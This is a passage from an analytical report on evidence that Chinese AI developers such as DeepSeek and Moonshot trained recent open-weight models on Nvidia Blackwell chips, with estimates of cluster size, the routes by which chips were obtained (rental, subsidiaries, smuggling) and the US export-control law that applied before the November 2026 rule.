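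Kimi K3.1-Pro may not be a separate case of Blackwell use. Moonshot released its weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has the same seed and layout as K3 and seems to be the same size. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) for K3, and *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, gives the same total for K3.1-Pro. These similarities fit DePue's suggestion that K3.1-Pro is K3 with more post-training. If so, K3.1-Pro inherited the pattern from K3, and the pattern doesn't show which chips were used for the extra training.

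Moonshot could instead have trained K3.1-Pro from scratch with an old seed, since a seed is only a number in a settings file and engineers often reuse one. Anyone can download both models' trained weights, and comparing them should reveal which happened. If K3.1-Pro is a continuation of K3, the weights that pretraining changed should still be very close to K3's. Two full training runs from the same starting values would normally end up much further apart, especially if the data or settings differed.

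### What the companies have said about their hardware

DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed using the H800 for earlier models, but the study's main table lists no hardware disclosure for any of the six newer models. Antipov writes that the companies have not released enough information to calculate exactly how many chips they used.

The most relevant published technical detail is in DeepSeek's V4 paper. DeepSeek tested a method that lets chips exchange data while they continue calculating, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. Software that used the method ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software without it on general inference work, and up to 1.96 times as fast on tasks that need quick responses, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. The tests show that DeepSeek had V4 software working on Huawei chips, but not that it pretrained V4 on them.

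Other details in *DeepSeek-V4* point toward Nvidia for part of post-training. DeepSeek calls Huawei's processors NPUs, but describes the cluster that generated answers for reinforcement learning as a "GPU cluster". It also used four-bit numbers during that generation, and multiplied them directly in one part of the model. This could be a weak hint of Blackwell, which has circuits for four-bit multiplication that Hopper lacks. But Huawei's Ascend 950 also supports four-bit arithmetic, and software can convert four-bit numbers to eight-bit ones before multiplying them. The hint also isn't evidence of which chips DeepSeek used for pretraining.

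In December 2025, the technology news site The Information published a report on smuggled chips that made a direct allegation against DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network. Its silence does not confirm or deny the allegation. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called it far-fetched.

### Estimating the size of the clusters

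Unemployment Labs estimated how many Blackwell chips each training run needed. These numbers have drawn attention because they suggest large clusters, and size has some legal importance under the November 2026 rule. The method is simple:

chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chip speed × 35% × length of run)

"Active parameters" are the weights a model uses for any one token, which are only a fraction of the total in every model in the estimate. For each token, training takes about two operations per active weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight, which gives the 6. The 35% allows for the time chips spend waiting or moving data instead of calculating.

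DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048 H800 chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 35% of that is about 346 trillion.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 9.5 billion chip-seconds, or 2.64 million chip-hours.

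DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pretraining, and the formula's estimate is within 1% of that figure. For a 54-day run, the formula gives about 2,030 chips, and DePue's version gives 2,000 to 2,500.

The agreement comes partly from choosing suitable inputs. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, for which the H800's top speed is twice as high. Applying 35% to that speed would halve the estimate. The length of the run matters as much. If DeepSeek had taken 90 days, the same work would have needed only about 1,220 chips. The formula estimates chip-hours, and a developer can reach the same total by using many chips briefly or fewer for longer.

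The study's estimates for the newer models assume runs of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
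| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |

With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, V4-Pro needs 9.7 × 10^24 operations for pretraining. A GB200 can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 35% utilization pretraining would take about 3.1 million chip-hours, or about 2,140 chips running for 60 days. That falls within DePue's best estimate.

For V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, the same arithmetic with B200s gives only 650 to 870 chips over six to eight weeks. DePue's best estimate is higher, perhaps because it is based on slower chips or includes work beyond pretraining. The formula leaves out post-training, experiments and failed runs, which add to a developer's total chip use.

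The estimate for K3 is harder to check. Hermes gives K3.1-Pro about 104 billion active parameters. If K3 has the same number, DePue's best estimate would imply 15 trillion to 33 trillion training tokens, a plausible but wide range.

This arithmetic can't show that Blackwell chips trained V4, because DePue's estimates explicitly assume that they did. Applying the formula to V3 tests whether it can predict cluster size when the training chip is already known. That test can't show whether the chip that started V4 also trained it, and the formula gives a cluster size for any chip entered.

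The amount of computing V4 needed does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell. On the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, pretraining would take about 41 days for V4-Flash and about 158 days for V4-Pro. Both runs would fit within the sixteen months between the releases of V3 and V4. However, the H800 cluster would have been slow for V4-Pro, and DeepSeek also needed chips for other models and experiments during that time. The new model design may also have run less efficiently on older chips.

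The cost figures depend on the same assumption and on another about who owned the chips. DePue used a price of about $70,000 per chip, derived from a Wall Street Journal report on roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, for use by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. At that price, the five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars. That total assumes no two models used the same chips, but two companies could have rented the same cluster at different times. Renting is also far cheaper than buying. At a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour, V4-Pro's 3.1 million chip-hours would cost about $12 million, while buying the 2,000 to 2,500 chips in DePue's estimate would cost $140 million to $175 million.

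## Where the chips were and who held them

On the figures above, renting the computing time for V4-Pro would have cost DeepSeek less than a tenth as much as buying the chips, and the weights would be the same either way. Unemployment Labs claims only that the four companies gained access to Blackwell chips. That could mean any of four things:

- The developer used a Blackwell chip.
- The developer owned it.
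- The chip was in China.
- Someone obtained the chip unlawfully.

The starting values are evidence only that the developer used the chip. The table shows how use, ownership and location can come apart.

| Arrangement | Developer used the chip | Developer owned it | Chip was in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting in a third country | Yes | No | No |
| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | Yes | Yes, through the subsidiary | No |
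| Buying smuggled servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renting servers inside China | Yes | No | Yes |

Smuggling is unlawful by definition. Whether anyone broke the law in the other three arrangements depends on the rules at the time and on how the owner obtained the servers.

### Three reported routes

The simplest route is for an operator in a third country to buy Nvidia servers and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. China Money Network quoted the investor Stephen Wu as saying that chips could be in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The practice is common enough that Nvidia has moved to limit it. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia's partners face a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers.

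A Chinese company can also own chips abroad through a subsidiary. The subsidiary buys the servers and installs them in a local data center, and engineers in China use them remotely. The engineers work much as they would on rented machines, but the Chinese group controls the hardware and can keep it as long as it likes. According to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), US officials had been examining whether companies used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

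The Information's December 2025 report on DeepSeek described one scheme for smuggling the chips into China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, shell companies first bought enough Nvidia servers to fill a data center in Southeast Asia. Contractors for the server makers inspected the installation and confirmed that it complied with export rules. Smugglers then took the data center apart and carried the servers into China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that dealers got the equipment through customs under false pretenses and reassembled it at Chinese facilities.

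The routes can overlap. A broker might smuggle servers into China and rent them to a developer. A foreign data center might rent its chips to Chinese customers for a year and then sell the chips to a smuggler.

### Why the trace cannot distinguish the routes

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows what the trace adds. The odds between two explanations after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

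Suppose nobody has yet examined a Chinese developer's new model. An analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer has no Blackwell chips, a 30% chance that it rents B200s abroad, a 10% chance that it owns B200s through a foreign subsidiary and a 20% chance that it uses smuggled B200s. These percentages are invented for the example. DePue then finds the 148-SM layout in the model.

Leaving aside the AMD possibility, a developer without Blackwell chips would not produce that layout. A B200 would produce the same layout in Johor as in Inner Mongolia. The analyst multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the chance of seeing the layout in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

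| Explanation | Before the trace | Chance of the layout | Product | After the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Blackwell chips | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B200s rented abroad | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 50% |
| B200s owned by a foreign subsidiary | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Smuggled B200s | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 33% |

The trace raises the probability of smuggling from 20% to 33%, and it raises the probability of renting by the same factor. The odds of renting versus smuggling remain 3 to 2 because the trace is equally likely under either explanation.

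This holds even if the chance of the layout is below 1. If training erased the pattern half the time, all three Blackwell rows would have a chance of 0.5 and the final column would be the same. It also holds for any starting percentages. An analyst who first thought smuggling was ten times as likely as renting should still think so after seeing the trace.

### Does the type of Blackwell chip hint at the route?

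The example assumes that any Blackwell chips the developer has are B200s. In practice, the routes may supply different mixes of chips, and then the difference between 148 and 152 SMs could be some evidence about which route was used.

Companies usually buy B200s and B300s in servers of eight. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's Grace processors, and the standard product is the NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. A GB300 rack is about 2 meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Information's sources said that smugglers and their customers preferred the eight-chip servers, which are easier to move and maintain. If they are right, the 148-SM layout should be more common among smuggled chips.

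Suppose that 80% of smuggled Blackwell chips have 148 SMs, but only 50% of those that Chinese companies rent abroad do. If we start with a 40% probability that the chips were smuggled and a 60% probability that they were rented, a 148-SM layout would raise the probability of smuggling to 52%, while a 152-SM layout would lower it to 21%.

Those updates would be worthwhile if the percentages were known, but nobody has published the mix of chips that Chinese developers rent. Eight-chip servers are also a standard product for lawful cloud companies, so the true difference between the routes could be small. The reported preference dates from 2025, before GB300 racks became widespread, and smugglers may since have found ways to move them. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that a Shanghai data center had one of the racks, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed they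 were too big to smuggle.

The chip type is therefore at most slight evidence of smuggling for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, and at most slight evidence against it for the other four models. DeepSeek has one model in each group.

### DeepSeek

Two sets of allegations place DeepSeek's chips in China. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips that had come into the country in pieces. If the report is right, someone got the chips into China unlawfully and DeepSeek used them, but DeepSeek could have either bought the servers itself or used a dealer's machines.

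Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and had received no tips about it. But the scheme could have worked without Nvidia knowing, because the sources said the servers passed inspection before anyone dismantled them.

The second allegation came from the unnamed US official who told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably part of a cluster at its data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the US government knew this and did not explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticized US export controls in general terms, without addressing whether DeepSeek had the chips.

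Both accounts place the chips in China, but they may not be independent. The Information published its report more than two months before the official spoke, and without knowing the official's source, nobody outside the government can tell whether Washington had separate evidence. The official did not name the model but expected its release as early as the following week. It was probably V4, which DeepSeek released in April.

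The trace corroborates both accounts on one point, that DeepSeek used Blackwell. This is some evidence for the accounts, because both came out before DeepSeek released V4, and a Hopper layout in both V4 models would have counted against them. V4-Flash's 148-SM layout also fits the eight-chip servers that the smugglers allegedly preferred. V4-Pro's 152-SM layout does not, so if DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on the chips that initialized it, the scheme either included other hardware or was not DeepSeek's only source.

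DePue's best estimates for the two V4 runs add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips, which fits "several thousand". This match doesn't show where the chips were or who held them, because DeepSeek would have needed the same number if it had rented them in Malaysia.

### Moonshot AI

The allegations against Moonshot involve several places and more than one way of getting chips. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the most specific one in July 2026. In a post on X quoted by ChinaTechNews, he wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. He alleged that this broke US export rules. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

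Kratsios made two claims that could have different legal consequences. "Acquired" suggests that Moonshot or a company acting for it owned servers, but the quoted words don't specify whether these were in China or belonged to a subsidiary abroad. "Accessed" suggests remote use of someone else's machines in Thailand. As Tom's Hardware notes, Beijing blocks imports of Blackwell chips to protect its domestic industry, which gives Moonshot a reason to keep hardware abroad.

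The trace supports Kratsios's claims more specifically than it supports the allegations about DeepSeek. Kratsios named the GB300, and four months later DePue reported that Kimi K3 had the layout of a GB200 or GB300. If K3's layout had matched that of Hopper or the B200, the claim that Moonshot trained it on GB300s would have looked doubtful. But the layout would be the same whether Moonshot owned the server or rented it in Thailand, so it doesn't favor either of Kratsios's claims over the other.

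Moonshot seems to have used more than one type of Blackwell chip, but Kratsios's quoted statement covers only GB300s, which would not explain the B200 or B300 layout in the newer part of Kimi K2.7-Code.

A later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), summarized financing documents that Bloomberg had obtained. The documents described an August 2026 agreement for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers, made by the US company Super Micro, in Qingyang, a city in western China. The rent was 432 million yuan (about $65 million), or roughly $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350% above the going rate in the United States.

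The ownership of these servers shows that several companies can stand between Nvidia and a developer. The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin had borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy them, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. It bought them from a company that mainly deals in alcoholic drinks. The documents did not show where that company had got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US license.

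Moonshot disputes the documents. It said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Super Micro said it did no business with them.

Even if the documents are accurate, these servers did not initialize K3. Moonshot released K3 in July, before the August agreement, and a B300 would have left a different layout from the one in K3. The agreement also came too late for K2.7-Code. Moonshot could have used the servers for extra training of K3.1-Pro, but they would have left no trace if that model is a continuation of K3. At eight chips per server, the agreement covered 256 chips, about a quarter of the lowest estimate of the number used for K3's full training run.

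Moonshot also looked for chips to rent outside China. Dobler (2026), in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*, relayed a CNBC report that Moonshot wanted at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, as many as the highest estimate for K3's training. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that Moonshot mostly wanted capacity to serve users, although it also asked about training clusters. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot then abandoned an agreement to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia after Washington announced the November 2026 rule.

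The European and Indonesian reports show that Moonshot was willing to rent abroad on a large scale, which makes it more likely that it had also done so for K3. But they describe plans from after K3's release, so neither plan could have supplied the chips used to start training K3.

### MiniMax and Ant Group

None of the reports about Inner Mongolia, Thailand or Qingyang concerns MiniMax or Ant Group. For these two companies, there is no earlier account for the trace to corroborate, and any argument for a particular route has to rely on what other Chinese companies are known or alleged to have done.

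The size of the runs reveals little about where the chips were or who held them. DePue's best estimates are equivalent to 63 to 75 eight-chip servers for MiniMax-M3 and 16 to 23 NVL72 racks for Ling-3.1-flash. Either company could rent that much from a single overseas operator. The Chinese black market may be able to supply it too, since a vendor there told the New York Times in 2024 about a single order for 2,000 chips, though of an earlier generation.

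The lack of public allegations against MiniMax and Ant Group is only weak evidence that they avoided smuggled chips, because journalists and US officials have concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models attracted the most attention. The allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot are also weak evidence about MiniMax and Ant Group, which could have obtained their chips from different suppliers.

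### How many Blackwell chips were available by each route

DePue's best estimates for the five training runs total between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwell chips. Smugglers and overseas data centers each seem to have handled far more than that, so it seems neither route can be ruled out for having too few chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimated number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because a Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. Epoch estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 alone, split roughly evenly between Hopper and Blackwell. The five runs would have needed only 5% to 7% of the roughly 140,000 Blackwell chips.

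The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from alleged diversions of chips outside China and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese black-market vendors by their typical sales. Their central results, 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch puts the share of diversion that comes to light at 10% to 80%.

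The allegations total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000 of them. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

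Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything in place (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In December it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment. Stanciuc also reports that Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300s into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company.

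That one month's imports would have been enough for all five training runs roughly twice over. Megaspeed could have kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, or someone could have moved them on to China. The import record fits either possibility, and no published evidence connects Megaspeed's chips to any of the six models.

Customs statistics and sales inside China provide further evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Financial Times found B200s on sale in China in 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The research organization C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research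 institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. A few dozen chips could generate a leading model's starting values, although they would not be enough to train it.

Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, so it can't show whether smuggling or renting supplies more computing power. About 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance were being installed in Malaysia, about four to five times as many as all five training runs needed. ByteDance made none of the six models, and the report doesn't connect its Malaysian chips to the companies that did.

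The strongest public evidence of Blackwell chips in China appeared on November 27, 2026, and it also has no known connection to the six models. The Business Times republished Bloomberg's findings from loan filings about the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack, identified by its serial number, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

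*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Shuoyao said its relationship with Megaspeed was limited to ordinary commercial cooperation. A borrower has a reason to exaggerate what it owns, but a serial number traceable to a manufacturer is harder to invent than a general description. These filings are better evidence of location than anything in the models' weights, because they tie particular hardware to a particular building. They don't show who used the hardware, and a single rack of 72 chips would have been far too small for any of the five training runs.

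## What US export rules forbade before November 19, 2026

The export rules relevant to the six models are those that applied before the November 2026 rule. Under those rules, sending a Blackwell chip to China required a license. Sending one to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad probably did too, though US officials disagreed in 2026 about whether the rules had covered such shipments. On the usual reading, a foreign data center could rent a chip's computing power to a Chinese customer without a license, unless the work was for certain weapons or military intelligence purposes.

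### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR cover items, meaning goods, software and technology. Shipping a server from Malaysia to Thailand is a reexport, and selling it to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Whether either needs a license depends on the type of item, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the manufacturer TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which makes an item produced abroad subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. All leading chip factories use such equipment.

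The version of the rule for advanced computing chips originally covered only chips bound for certain countries, or for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS extended it worldwide in January 2025, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026. Both the original and the worldwide scope include chips going to China, so the EAR applied to those chips even if they came from Taiwan.

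### The license requirement for Blackwell

BIS gives each kind of controlled item a classification number. Advanced chips are in class 3A090 and the computers that contain them are in 4A090. The most restricted group of chips, 3A090.a, includes any with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 40,000, more than eight times the threshold.

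BIS's first version of the test, in October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay below that limit, so it could lawfully sell the chip in China until the rules changed in October 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-exchange limit from the test, so slowing a Blackwell chip's connections would not have exempted it.

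The 2023 rule also added a headquarters test. From then on, an advanced chip needed a license if it was going to China or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. The same test applied to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS could license Blackwell chips bound for China, but it reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, but only for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. All four Blackwell types in the study are more powerful than the H200, so the presumption of denial still applied to them.

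### What counts as knowledge

BIS can fine a company for exporting a chip without a required license even if the company didn't know it needed one. Criminal punishment requires a willful violation. Other parts of the EAR apply only to people who had "knowledge" of some fact, such as a buyer's plan to send the chips on to China.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. For example, a distributor might sell 500 Blackwell servers, without asking any questions, to a three-month-old company with no data center and no other customers. If the servers end up in China, the distributor may have had knowledge in the legal sense even if no one told it where they were going.

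General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from buying, selling, moving, storing or using an item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A developer that took no part in smuggling a chip could therefore still break the rules by using it, if it knew the chip had been smuggled. But the prohibition requires an underlying violation, so it does not apply if the chip reached its data center lawfully and has been used lawfully there.

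### The argument that renting was lawful

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent bought 1,000 B200s in late 2025 and installed them in Johor. BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for such a sale. A developer in Hangzhou then rented the chips over the internet and trained a model on them. The chips stayed in Johor, and the Malaysian company continued to own and run them, so the rental was not a new export or reexport of the chips.

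The trained weights did cross a border when the developer downloaded them. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a control on model weights, but it covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, and the six models in the study are all open-weight. BIS also never enforced the rule.

BIS had accepted the central part of this argument. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations cover items, and a customer who rents computing time receives a service.

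Wiley concludes that before the November 2026 rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would require a license. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the view that cloud computing power is not an export is nearly twenty years old.

Some in Congress also thought that BIS needed more power. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, prompted partly by what many saw as a gap in that authority. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill's aim as clarifying that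 some remote access falls within US export control authority. If the bill only clarified the law, BIS might have had the power already. Either way, a 2026 vote by one chamber is weak evidence of what older laws meant.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "loopholes" that China had been "exploiting for years", as quoted in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A loophole is normally a legal way around a rule, so although Moolenaar was not giving a legal opinion, even this strong supporter of the controls did not describe the practice as plainly illegal.

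The investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* that US controls restrict where a chip goes and "not who uses it". This is too broad, because the headquarters test depends on who receives the chip, and other rules depend on what the user is doing with it. Wiley explains that BIS's position that remote use of hosted software was not an export applied only if the customer could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

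More importantly, the argument covers only the customer's access, not the earlier delivery of the chips. If someone smuggled them into Malaysia or lied about the buyer, renting them out afterward does not make the delivery lawful. The case is harder when an operator buys chips for one Chinese customer. For example, the customer might choose the hardware, sign a five-year contract before the operator orders it, and pay enough to cover the whole purchase. The customer would never take delivery, but it would get nearly everything an owner gets.

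The EAR describe an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. A remote customer uses the chips but does not receive them, which supports the view that the operator is the end user even under the five-year contract. A government lawyer could argue that the operator was only holding the chips for the Chinese company, so the supplier needed a license under the headquarters test. That argument would be much weaker against an ordinary cloud provider that bought chips for many customers and later rented some to a Chinese laboratory.

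### Training for weapons or military intelligence

On May 13, 2025, BIS published a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. It warned that a license may be required when a party has knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence work or a military intelligence organization. The warning covered three situations:

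- A supplier sends chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training. BIS treats this as a possible in-country transfer, because the end use has changed.
- A US citizen, resident or company supports such training anywhere in the world.

The second situation matters most for renting. A cloud provider could need a license because of what a remote customer is doing, even though the chips don't move and the provider may have bought them lawfully. A provider therefore could not rely on the 2009 opinion for every customer.

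The policy statement also supports the view that ordinary commercial renting was lawful. If training any model for a Chinese company had already required a license, the conditions about weapons and military intelligence would have been unnecessary. But BIS did not promise that all other training was lawful. It was applying existing rules on dangerous end uses to AI training, and those rules covered only part of what the EAR prohibit.

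For a commercial language model, knowledge would be hard to prove. Almost any capable model could help a military intelligence agency in some way, and anyone can download an open-weight model. An agency's later use of a model therefore does not show that the cloud provider expected that use during training. A contract between the developer and the agency would be much stronger evidence if the cloud provider knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out.

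### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The headquarters test covered overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies from 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule made its later status unclear. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that it created a worldwide license requirement for the most restricted chips, with compliance generally required from May 15, 2025. A requirement covering every country would make a separate test for Chinese subsidiaries largely redundant.

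Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the rule's text in the regulations until November 2026, so exporters had to work out which parts they could ignore. Morrison Foerster says there is still a lack of clarity about parts of the rule that had repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance.

By June 2026, some officials feared that Chinese companies had taken advantage of the confusion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported their concern that companies such as Alibaba could legally buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in most countries outside China. This gap in the rules emerged after the May 2025 changes.

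BIS tried to settle the question with guidance on May 31, 2026. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed that advanced chips needed a license if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself was located. Other officials disputed that a gap had ever existed.

The table shows the position for a Blackwell chip that someone shipped at different times.

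| Date of shipment | To a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | To China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 15, 2025 | No license needed | License needed | License needed |
| May 15, 2025, to May 30, 2026 | Needed on paper, but BIS did not enforce this | Disputed | License needed |
| May 31 to November 18, 2026 | Needed on paper, but BIS did not enforce this | License needed, according to BIS | License needed |

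The government has a good argument that sellers needed a license to supply Chinese subsidiaries during the disputed period. The worldwide requirement was still in the regulations and covered those subsidiaries. If the May 2025 announcement did remove it, the earlier rules would naturally have returned, including the headquarters test, under which these sales also needed a license. The announcement was also about dropping a worldwide system that burdened US allies, and nobody would have expected it to open the market to Chinese companies.

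The seller's best reply is that it lacked fair notice of the rule. BIS had told exporters that it would not enforce the rule in the regulations, but had not published a replacement. If officials worried that the purchases had been legal, a seller could reasonably have thought so too. US courts are reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule they could not have understood at the time. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court threw out a fine because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given the company fair warning of how it interpreted its own regulations.

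BIS's May 2026 guidance is some evidence of what the rule already meant, but it came too late to give notice to anyone who had already shipped the chips. A seller who asked BIS in 2025 and was told that subsidiaries needed a license would have a much weaker fair-notice defense than one who relied on the public announcement. The defense would also be weak for a buyer that concealed its Chinese parent, because concealment suggests that the buyer thought the parent mattered.

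The disputed period is the one most relevant to the six models. Blackwell chips began shipping in large numbers only around the start of 2025. DeepSeek released both V4 models in April 2026, so the chips that initialized them must have reached a data center before the May 31 guidance. The same is very likely true of MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3, which came out in June and July, probably after months of training. Ling-3.1-flash came out in October, so its chips could have arrived before or after the guidance.

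### What BIS later wrote about earlier deployments

In November 2026, BIS described the older law in the introduction to its new rule. Morrison Foerster wrote that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS's account of the old law is broad enough, some rentals that most lawyers considered lawful may have involved a violation.

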